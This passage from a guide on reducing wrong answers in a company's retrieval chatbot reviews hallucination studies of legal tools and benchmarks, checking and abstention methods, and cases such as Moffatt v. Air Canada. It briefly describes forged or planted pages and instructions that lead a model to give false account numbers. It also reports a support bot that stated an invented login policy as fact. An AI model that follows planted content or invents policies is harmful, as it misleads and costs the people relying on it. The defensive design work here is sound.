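| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
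| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three retrieval tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the two from Thomson Reuters (Westlaw and Practical Law) also answered fewer questions, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Some of the apparent benefit of retrieval therefore came from declining to answer.

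The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. That would require running the same model with and without a database, and the companies disclose little about their systems. Magesh and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its error rate. The tools' hallucination rates of 17% to 33% show that retrieval hadn't eliminated hallucinations, although some of the advertising claimed it had. These rates don't estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions.

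Westlaw's rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. One false claim was enough to make the whole answer count as hallucinated. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false (an illustration), the share of answers with at least one false claim would be

$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 10\%\ \text{for 5 claims}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.98^{15}\approx 26\%\ \text{for 15.}$$

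The company can take advantage of this by having its chatbot answer the expense question in one sentence.

### Why the legal tools went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out the likely cause of an error. Some errors had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI (%) | Westlaw (%) | Practical Law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
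| Source didn't apply (overruled, wrong court or place) | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Poor retrieval contributed to almost half of the errors in Lexis+ AI, whereas Westlaw's chatbot often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them. In one answer, it presented a statement by the defendant as the court's view. Better search would reduce errors much more in Lexis+ AI than in Westlaw, so a company should examine its own chatbot's errors before adopting a fix that worked for another.

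Lexis+ AI described an old rule on searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. A chatbot could easily make the same error with an expense policy that mentions the former 90-day limit, giving the old number as current and citing the policy as its source.

Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter sense than computer scientists do. Their study counts a legal answer as "misgrounded" if it accurately repeats an overruled case, because the case no longer states the law. In the terms used for the company's chatbot, that answer would be grounded but incorrect. LexisNexis used a much looser standard, and its promise was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. It is therefore useful to ask a chatbot's seller what it counts as a hallucination.

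### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters product

The first release of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, and it was debatable whether this was a fair choice. That chatbot searches articles on legal practice by the company's lawyers, and the articles don't cover everything in the court decisions and statutes that lawyers research. This gap explains most of its incomplete answers.

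Magesh and colleagues replied that they had asked for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which does search court decisions, and that Thomson Reuters had refused three times. They added that the company offers both products on the Westlaw platform and markets Practical Law for general legal research. The objection to the first test was still reasonable. After the first release, Thomson Reuters gave them access to AI-Assisted Research, and they ran the questions on it in late May 2024. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Practical Law but also hallucinated about twice as often, so the fairer test didn't support the advertising.

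These products have changed since the tests. LexisNexis soon released a second version, and the language models of early 2024 are long out of date. The figures still show how far a seller's claims can differ from an independent measurement.

### Newer measurements

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests from Google and covers newer models. In the Search test, models answer 1,884 difficult questions using the same web search engine, so differences in their scores come from the models. The "wrong" column includes every question that a model neither answered correctly nor declined.

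| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 21.5 | 18.5 |

Of these five models, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave the fewest wrong answers. The company should probably prioritize having fewer wrong answers for questions about payments, where a wrong answer is far worse than no answer, and having more correct answers for questions about the canteen.

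The row for Gemini 2.5 Flash compares performance with and without retrieval unusually directly. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that this model answered correctly without searching, so its score without search was zero by design. With search, it answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly. The selection exaggerates the gain, because the removed questions were the ones where the model didn't need help. But the test resembles a company's situation in one respect, because the company's own rules are also absent from the model's training.

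Even with search, the model answered almost a fifth of the questions incorrectly. Many of the questions require several steps, such as finding the earliest film by the creator of a certain television series, and are much harder than a question about an expense limit.

The Grounding test involves no search. It gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tells it to use nothing else. Two other models judge the response, which fails if any claim lacks support or if it avoids answering the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and the newer GPT-5.1 only 50.0%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better grounded.

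It would be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of even the best model's answers were ungrounded. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges with people on 320 responses, of which about 79% were grounded. One judge agreed with the people 76% of the time and the other 72%, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed more often than either. The researchers chose these two because they were better at catching ungrounded responses, but they also rejected many good ones. They approved 83% and 73% of the grounded responses. If they made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard, a model whose every response was grounded would score only about

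$$\frac{83\%+73\%}{2}=78\%.$$

The best models may therefore be much closer to perfect than their scores suggest. The ranking is more informative than the scores, though Google designed the test and one of the two judges is a Google model. Another Google model was the only judge for the Search test.

### Why summarising is easier than answering from a search

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, has models summarise articles and uses its own detector to count the summaries with unsupported content. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's older table, the best models had rates of 0.6% to 0.8%. Later that year the company replaced the 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and more technical. The lowest rate rose to 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. The rates rose because the test was harder, not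 because the models had become worse. Rates were higher for long articles and technical ones, both of which are common in an engineering wiki.

Neither table predicts how often the company's chatbot will be wrong. Vectara's test gives the model an article to summarise, so it covers only two of the six causes, misreading a passage and adding claims from training. It doesn't test whether the search finds the right text, whether that text is the current version, or whether the model can tell if it contains an answer. The model can also leave a difficult sentence out of a summary, but it can't answer an employee who asks for the expense deadline without giving that particular fact.

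Scores from different tests may not show which task is harder. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the FACTS Search test than on the Grounding test, even though it had to find its own sources in the Search test. A Search answer needs only one short fact, whereas a Grounding response is long and fails if any claim lacks support.

The measured rate also depends on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a newer method from Vectara in which a language model judges summaries and answers to questions with the help of hallucinations that people have marked. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7% there but failed 25.8% of the FACTS Grounding test, so a seller could accurately quote either number.

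### When the passages don't contain the answer

To separate the model's errors from those of the search, evaluators have to check whether the model had enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if there is an answer *A′* that is plausible for *Q* given the information in *C*. The information must support a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text doesn't qualify.

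Here is how the definition applies to the expense question:

| Passages the model receives | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| The current policy: 30 days | Yes |
| Only a ticket about uploading receipts | No |
| Only the old wiki page: 90 days | Yes, although the answer is wrong |
| Both pages, with nothing to show which one applies | No |
| Both pages, and the policy says that it replaces the wiki page | Yes |

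The third row follows from the definition, which deliberately leaves out the true answer so that software can apply it while the chatbot is running, when nobody knows that answer yet. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult cases that people had also labelled. Given only the question, the passages, instructions and one example, it was right 93% of the time. The sample was small, with about eight errors, and a company's own documents might well be harder to judge.

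Joren and colleagues then used these labels to compare models on three public sets of questions. With retrieval, the models gave more correct answers, but they also abstained less, that is, they declined fewer questions:

| Model | Declined without retrieval (%) | Declined with retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |

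It is good for models to decline less often when the passages contain the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the stronger models also tended to answer wrongly instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the context makes a model more confident, even if it doesn't answer the question. A contractor who asks about her deadline could be worse off with a chatbot that retrieves three tickets about expenses than with one that retrieves nothing and tells her so.

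The models also made errors when the context was sufficient. They usually answered wrongly more often than they declined, and smaller models such as Gemma 2 often did one or the other. Better search is therefore not enough to prevent wrong answers, which is consistent with the large share of reasoning errors in Westlaw's chatbot.

The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes the answer came from training, either alone or combined with partial information in the passages. Some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. A few cases were labeling errors. A chatbot that declines whenever the context is insufficient would lose these answers, so the threshold the company sets for declining matters.

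### Noise, gaps and conflicts in company documents

Most of these tests use public questions, but Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built the 983 cases in *EnterpriseRAG* from 491 real questions in the logs of working company systems in China, in fields such as energy, medicine, law and finance. In 447 cases, the search results include irrelevant passages, which they call noise. In 227, the passages are on the right topic but don't contain enough to answer the question, and in 309 they contradict each other.

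The models did poorly on the last two kinds. In the cases with a gap, declining was always the right response, but the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined only 42.7% of the time. One small Qwen model declined 6.6% of the time. Where passages conflicted, DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most conflicts, at 44.3%, while GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%. On the noisy cases, the passages supported at most 77% of the claims in a model's answers.

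Miao and colleagues made more than 90% of the gaps and conflicts themselves, because the logs contained so few. Only 12 gaps and 27 conflicts occurred naturally, next to the 447 noisy cases:

$$\frac{12+27}{12+27+447}\approx 8\%$$

The benchmark shows how models handle a gap or a conflict, but both are much more common in it than in real use. The artificial conflicts were about as hard to recognise as the natural ones, though 27 natural cases are too few to be sure. A language model did much of the scoring, and it agreed with experts on 88% of the 150 answers that both scored.

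Some of the prompts told the model what to do if sources disagreed or information was missing. With such an instruction, all 13 models recognised conflicts more often, but only two declined to answer significantly more often when the answer was missing. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may have contributed. The result is still plausible, because two different deadlines in the context are easy to see, whereas a model has to check the whole context to notice that a deadline is missing. The company should tell its chatbot to report conflicts, which takes only one sentence in the prompt, but it should not expect a similar sentence to solve the problem of missing information.

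The headline result of the study needs some interpretation. The best model followed 83.8% of the individual instructions in the noisy cases but satisfied every instruction in only 26.8% of them, and Miao and colleagues call this a collapse. Each prompt contained about eight instructions. If a model follows each one independently 83.8% of the time, it will follow all eight in

$$0.838^{8}\approx 24\%$$

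of cases. The low figure is about what one would expect from adding up ordinary lapses. It is a good reason to keep the operator's instructions short, particularly if the important ones concern conflicts and missing answers.

### When a passage contradicts the model's training

A passage can also conflict with something the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. They asked each of six models a question without any text, then supplied a passage containing either the true answer or one they had altered, and checked which answer the model gave.

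| Model | Followed a wrong passage although it had known the answer (%) | Kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

Models were more likely to follow a passage when their confidence in their own initial answer was low, and less likely when the passage was far from that answer. For example, the maximum daily dose of one drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It accepted an altered passage that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg.

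Wu and colleagues treat following a wrong passage as a fault, which is right for general knowledge. But a company's chatbot has to follow its documents, and 90 days is an ordinary limit, so nothing about it suggests that the old page is wrong. A model that was better at resisting wrong passages would hardly help here, and might do harm if it also rejected an unusual but correct rule.

The right-hand column matters more to the company. If its policy allowed 60 days, a model that would otherwise answer 30 might occasionally still do so when given the correct page. The models in the test did this 4% to 7% of the time. The builder can look for such errors by asking the chatbot about rules that differ from those of most other companies.

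All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. The closest newer evidence is from *EnterpriseRAG*, which tests conflicts between two passages. It shows that models released in 2025 still miss most of these conflicts, but it does not measure how readily they replace a correct answer from training with a wrong one from a passage.

### Working out where the errors come from

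Once somebody has labelled a sample of questions by whether the context was sufficient, the company can split its error rate in two. If *s* is the share of questions with sufficient context, *e*₁ the share of those that the chatbot answers wrongly, and *e*₀ the share it answers wrongly when the context is insufficient, then

$$\text{total error}=s\,e_1+(1-s)\,e_0$$

Suppose the context is sufficient for 90% of questions, and 5% of the answers to those are wrong. Of the other 10% of questions, the chatbot answers half wrongly. These numbers are invented, although the 10% is close to the 8% of natural cases with gaps or conflicts in *EnterpriseRAG*. The total is

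$$0.90\times 0.05+0.10\times 0.50=0.045+0.050=9.5\%$$

More than half of the wrong answers come from the 10% of questions that lacked evidence. A company would miss these errors and measure a wrong-answer rate of 5% if it tested its chatbot only on questions it knew the documents could answer and the search always found the right page.

The formula also shows what different improvements would achieve:

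| Improvement | Total error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| The chatbot makes half as many errors when the context is sufficient | 7.25 |
| Half as many questions lack sufficient context | 7.25 |
| The chatbot gives half as many wrong answers when the context is insufficient | 7.0 |

The three improvements reduce wrong answers by about the same amount here, so the company can start with the cheapest, which may be writing down the missing rules, such as the contractors' deadline. Getting the chatbot to decline more often does slightly better in the table, but the total counts only wrong answers, not any correct answers the chatbot would stop giving.

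Outdated pages limit what a better model can do. The old wiki page counts as sufficient context, so the errors it causes are part of the 5%. If such pages accounted for two of those five percentage points, a model that never misread anything would still leave a total error of

$$0.90\times 0.02+0.10\times 0.50=6.8\%.$$

A better search wouldn't necessarily help with these errors either, so somebody has to correct the page or take it out of the index.

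## Checking answers, declining to answer and passing questions to people

Some answers will still be wrong even with better documentation and a better model, so the company's software should also check each answer before an employee sees it. The software can remove claims that the retrieved passages don't support and send a question to a staff member when the evidence looks weak.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

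Suppose the expense policy requires employees to file a claim within 30 days of the end of a trip and to attach receipts. The chatbot drafts an answer that cites the policy: "You have 30 days from the date of purchase. Your manager can extend this. Attach your receipts."

The software has a model split the draft into claims that each state one fact. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) gives rules for this step. Each claim must make sense on its own, so the model replaces "this" with, for example, "the deadline for expense claims", and it skips phrases that state no fact. The software then pairs each claim with its cited passage, and a model judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

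| Claim | Verdict | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| An employee has 30 days to file an expense claim | Supported | Keeps it |
| The 30 days start on the date of purchase | Contradicted | Has the model rewrite it from the passage |
| A manager can extend the deadline | Not addressed | Deletes it |
| An employee must attach receipts | Supported | Keeps it |

Deleting a claim is simple but can make the rest of the answer misleading. If the policy allowed 60 days for trips abroad and the checker wrongly removed that part, an employee back from Japan would read only "30 days". Rewriting preserves more of the answer. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a procedure in which three models vote on each sentence, and a model rewrites any sentence that fails until it passes. The procedure was used to build a dataset, a task where time hardly matters. A live chatbot should stop after one or two rewrites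 and withhold the answer if the failed claim is the one the employee asked about.

Guo and Wei tested a rule that requires a citation in every sentence. The rule makes it easier to match each sentence with its source, but it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the sentence.

The software can also check the evidence before the model writes an answer. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal assistant at Bloomberg that 55 employees tried for a month, asking about 4,000 questions. Some of its links led to pages that didn't exist, and some citations pointed to real documents that didn't contain the claim. In the new version, a model first copies the relevant passages word for word. The software then calculates the share of five-word sequences in each copy that also occur in the cited document. A 24-word copy has 20 such sequences, so if 15 match, the overlap is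 0.75.

The software keeps the copy if the overlap is above 0.7. If the overlap is lower, it keeps only the matching part. If there is none, it searches the other retrieved documents for the text, corrects the citation if it finds a match, and otherwise drops the copy. A model then writes the answer from the remaining copies. On about 500 questions from the trial, ordinary prompts led to links outside the search results in 18% to 54% of answers, depending on the prompt and model. The new version produced none. Matching words takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't detect when the final answer misrepresents a passage that the model copied correctly.

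### How accurate the checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares programs that judge whether a document supports a claim. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a program accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.5% on 29,320 claims, practically level with the best published system. They sell GauntletScore, but they fixed its settings before the test and published its verdicts, so others can check the score. The program combines three commercial models. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared it with each model used alone, including these two:

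| Checker | Supported claims kept (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Fast model that returns only probabilities | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

The three scores are close, but the fast model misses almost a third of unsupported claims and the frontier model rejects a fifth of supported ones, so a company choosing a checker needs to know both error rates.

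It also needs to know how rare unsupported claims are. RAGTruth, the part of the benchmark built for retrieval systems, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore kept 84.9% of the former and caught 90.8% of the latter, so it rejected

$$15{,}102\times 0.151\approx 2{,}280\ \text{supported claims}\quad\text{and}\quad 1{,}269\times 0.908\approx 1{,}152\ \text{unsupported ones.}$$

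Two thirds of the checker's rejections were therefore mistakes. But only 0.9% of the claims it accepted were unsupported, compared with 7.8% before the check. Longer answers are more likely to lose a supported claim. If a checker keeps 84.9% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will accept every claim in an answer with three supported claims only 61% of the time. This is another reason for the company to keep answers short.

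An average can also hide lower accuracy on the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Verdicts can also change between runs. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* repeated its check, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed.

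When two of GauntletScore's models were both confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, though this settled only a fifth of the claims. The company could accept such claims immediately and check the rest for longer or with a third model.

### Citations that support a claim the model got elsewhere

A passage can support a claim even if the model never used it. A model might write "30 days" because many firms in its training data allow that, then cite the expense policy because the number appears there. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if, in addition, the document was retrieved and influenced what the model wrote.

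Researchers tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for retrieval. After it answered a question, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it without any context to a different document, and asked again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

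Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they say that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The 57% is how often the model cited a page planted as bait, not how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may also have used the right page and then added a careless second citation. The experiment tested only a compressed version of one model, which is now old. It still shows that a model can cite a page merely because the page contains the right words.

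An employee who wants to know the deadline loses little if the chatbot's answer came from somewhere other than the cited policy, as long as the policy supports it. The answer's source matters more to whoever maintains the index, because correcting the cited page may not change the answer. Wallat and colleagues propose a condition that the company can test. If somebody changes 30 days to 47 in a test copy of the policy, the chatbot should answer 47 or cite other evidence. If it still answers 30 and cites the policy, the citation doesn't show where the number came from.

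### When the cited page is false

Neither kind of check catches an answer based on the fraudster's forged wiki page. If the answer repeats the false account number and cites that page, it is fully grounded and its citation is correct and faithful, so a more accurate checker would be more likely to pass it.

The software has to check an answer's source as well as its text. The page's trust level and expiry date show whether it is suitable and current, and a recent change to bank details is a warning sign. The strongest check compares the answer with a system of record, the database that the company treats as authoritative for one kind of fact. For bank accounts, this is the finance department's supplier file. The software looks up the supplier there and compares the numbers digit by digit, without using a model.

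| Answer | Does the passage support it? | Is the source suitable and current? | Does the system of record agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's account, from the forged wiki page | Yes | No | No |
| 90 days, from the old wiki page | Yes | No | No, if the expense software enforces 30 |
| "A manager can extend the deadline", citing the policy | No | Yes | No record exists |
| A false account that finance recorded after a forged letter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

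The third row is a reason to keep the support check, because the source is sound but the model invented the claim. In the last row, the fraudster has deceived the finance department itself, and only a phone call to the supplier would reveal the fraud.

Few facts have a system of record. Bank accounts, prices and leave balances usually have one, but the steps for restarting a build server don't, so the company has to rely on the page's owner and date for those steps.

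### Answering fewer questions to make fewer errors

A chatbot can also avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer. At the 9.5% error rate in the earlier illustration, answering 1,000 questions produces 95 wrong answers. If the software instead sent the 200 questions with the weakest evidence to staff, and 32 of its other 800 answers were wrong, the error rate on the questions it answered would be 4%.

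Researchers describe this trade with two numbers, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calculates at every possible threshold to draw a curve. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{800}{1{,}000}=80\%\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{32}{800}=4\%$$

The chatbot avoids 63 wrong answers but also withholds 137 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose each referral takes $10 of staff time, and a wrong answer about expenses costs $60 in rejected claims and correspondence. Answering everything then costs 95 × $60 = $5,700, while the selective chatbot costs

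$$32\times \$60+200\times \$10=\$3{,}920.$$

For questions about the canteen, where a wrong answer might cost $5, answering everything costs $475 and using the selective chatbot costs $2,160. The company should therefore set different thresholds for different subjects.

The threshold follows from the same costs. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. The chatbot should answer when this is lower than the cost of a referral:

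$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}<C_{\text{referral}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-\frac{C_{\text{referral}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

For expenses, this gives 1 − 10/60, or about 83%. For the canteen, the result is negative, so the chatbot should always answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the penalty for errors against the penalty for rejecting a case.

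*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the quantities in one score, where τ is the threshold:

$$U_{\tau}=\text{coverage}\times(1-\text{selective risk}-\tau)$$

At the 83% threshold, a chatbot that answers everything scores 0.072 and the selective chatbot scores 0.101. Multiplying these scores by the $60 cost of an error gives savings of $4.30 and $6.08 per question compared with referring everything to staff. The calculation assumes staff always answer correctly. If they were wrong 5% of the time, each referral would cost another $3.

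### Why stated confidence needs calibration

The threshold is useful only if the software has a realistic value for *p*. A model will give a percentage if asked, but nothing guarantees that its answers are right that often. To calibrate it, the company asks the chatbot questions with known answers and records how often it is right at each level of stated confidence. In this invented example, the 1,000 questions serve as the test:

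| Stated confidence | Questions | Wrong answers | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 95% | 300 | 22 | 93% |
| 90% | 120 | 36 | 70% |
| 70% | 80 | 27 | 66% |

If the software used the stated 90%, it would answer those 120 questions, because 90% is above the 83% threshold. The 36 errors would cost $2,160, whereas referring all 120 questions costs $1,200. If it uses the measured 70%, it refers them, and the remaining 800 answers contain 32 errors. Someone has to repeat the measurement after every change of model. The figure in the last row is based on only 80 questions and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

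Other signals can replace stated confidence, though none is reliable everywhere. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests having a model verify its own answers. When the small model Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions on a science test, its error rate was 27.1% with this method and 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On a test of common misconceptions, the gap was smaller, at 39.5% against 44.4%, and a different probability score did better than either. A company can't know in advance which of these results it would get on its own documents.

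*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes a method that runs before the model writes anything and estimates from the pattern of similarity scores whether the search has found the answer. It takes less than a millisecond, so the company could use it to skip questions where the search has probably failed, with little computation. *SURE-RAG* (2026) scores a draft answer instead, and lowers the score when the passages disagree or cover the question poorly.

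A planted page written to match the question can make all of these signals look good. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports that an ordinary relevance score hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones when the evidence was deliberately biased. A model trained to recognise fragile evidence did much better. Dropping the 20% of questions to which it gave the lowest confidence scores raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, and dropping half raised it to 78.0%. Even then, more than a fifth of the remaining answers were wrong, so a confidence threshold can't replace the check against finance's records.

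### What the employee should see

Many chatbots cite their sources and leave the final check to the reader, but studies suggest that readers seldom open them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, who clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. The count included only the first three sources in each summary.

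Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a citation to see its address could count as a check. Citations increased people's trust in an answer, but five increased it no more than one. Citations that the researchers had picked at random from other questions also increased trust, though less than valid ones did.

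*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study of nine chatbots in which 12 students had to judge whether answers were accurate. The students still hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the references on every chatbot, and they mostly gave satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. Checking seems to be largely a personal habit, since 82 participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) consulted outside sources for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

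None of these studies observed employees using a company's chatbot, and people may be more careful with their own expenses. But if employees checked one answer in ten at random, they would look up only about three of the 32 wrong answers. The chatbot should therefore show the evidence without requiring a click. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people three designs for displaying sources, such as highlighted text and pop-up panels with excerpts, and all three hid the details until somebody clicked. The company's chatbot could instead display this under every answer (the details are invented):

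| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | You have 30 days from the end of your trip. |
| Quotation | "Employees must file claims within 30 days of the end of a trip." |
| Source | Expense policy. Owner: HR. Last confirmed: 2 March 2026 |
| Conflict | An expired wiki page gives 90 days. HR is checking it. |
| Help | A button that sends the question and the answer to HR |

The software should copy the quotation from the index, and the owner and date from the document register, because the model could get them wrong. The assistant at Bloomberg also highlights the quoted text in the original document, and Kabra and colleagues made each citation lead directly to that text so the reader doesn't have to search a long page.

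A quotation makes a forged page more convincing too, so the source line should include a clear warning that any employee can edit a wiki page. It is unknown how many employees would take notice of the warning.

### Questions that always go to a person

For some questions, the threshold is too high for any confidence score. Suppose a payment to the wrong account costs $40,000 and a referral still costs $10. The chatbot would need to be right with a probability of at least

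$$1-\frac{10}{40{,}000}=99.975\%.$$

To show the chatbot was this reliable, the company would need it to answer about 12,000 test questions without an error. It is cheaper to send every question about payment details to finance. The chatbot can link to the supplier's entry in the finance system but shouldn't state the account number.

Legal, health and safety questions should go to a person too, because one wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit or an injury. But someone with a safety question can't wait in a queue. If someone asks what to do about a chemical spill, the software should immediately show the emergency number and the approved instructions, unchanged, while it alerts the safety officer.

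The software has to apply these rules because a planted instruction could make the model treat a question about a bank account as routine. The software can look for certain words in the question and for retrieved pages whose owners have labelled them payment, legal or safety. It can also block any draft answer that contains an account number, in case an employee asks only "where do I send the money?"

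The person who receives the question needs the retrieved passages and the reason for the referral, and the employee needs to know who will reply and when. At ten minutes each, 200 referrals take about 33 hours. If nobody has that time, employees will wait for days and then guess, and the careful threshold will have achieved little. Adding the missing rules to the handbook permanently reduces the number of referrals.

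### Who pays for an invented rule

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

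In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal member rejected this defence because the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

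The airline gave no details of how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model. Either way, checking whether the linked page supported the chatbot's answer would have caught the error. Moffatt waited 15 months for the money, even though an Air Canada employee had admitted within three months that the chatbot's words were misleading.

Cursor, a programming tool, had a similar problem in April 2025. Some users were logged out when they switched devices, and a support agent called "Sam" told them by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that the policy did not exist and that Sam was a bot. Users cancelled their subscriptions before co-founder Michael Truell apologised. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, a software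 fault had caused the logouts. Cursor refunded the user who had complained and began labelling replies written by AI. Sending any question without a matching policy page to a person would probably have prevented the invented answer, and might have revealed the fault sooner.

Cursor has continued to use AI for support. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, quotes Truell as saying that an AI system now handles 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees. This figure measures coverage and means little without the system's error rate on those tickets.

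An employee who files an expense claim late, on day 60, because the chatbot's answer gave a 90-day deadline is in much the same position as Moffatt, although that ruling concerned a customer and employment law may differ. The company can decide before launch that finance will pay such claims if the wrong answer appears in the chatbot's log. The company, which can correct the page, then bears the cost rather than the employee, who had no reason to doubt the answer.

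## Testing before release, and finding and removing a bad document afterwards

Finding wrong answers before launch costs less than compensating for them afterwards. The company can test the chatbot with questions whose answers are known and with harmless versions of bad documents. Other bad documents will arrive after launch, so the company also needs records that let someone trace a wrong answer to its source.

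### Questions and planted documents

The questions should come from old helpdesk tickets and intranet searches. People who write test questions with the handbook open tend to borrow its wording, which makes the search look better than it is. The owner of each page confirms the expected answer and marks the passages that contain it. The numbers in this test set are invented:

| Group | Number | Example | Expected result |
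|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 500 | How long do I have to file an expense claim? | 30 days, citing the policy |
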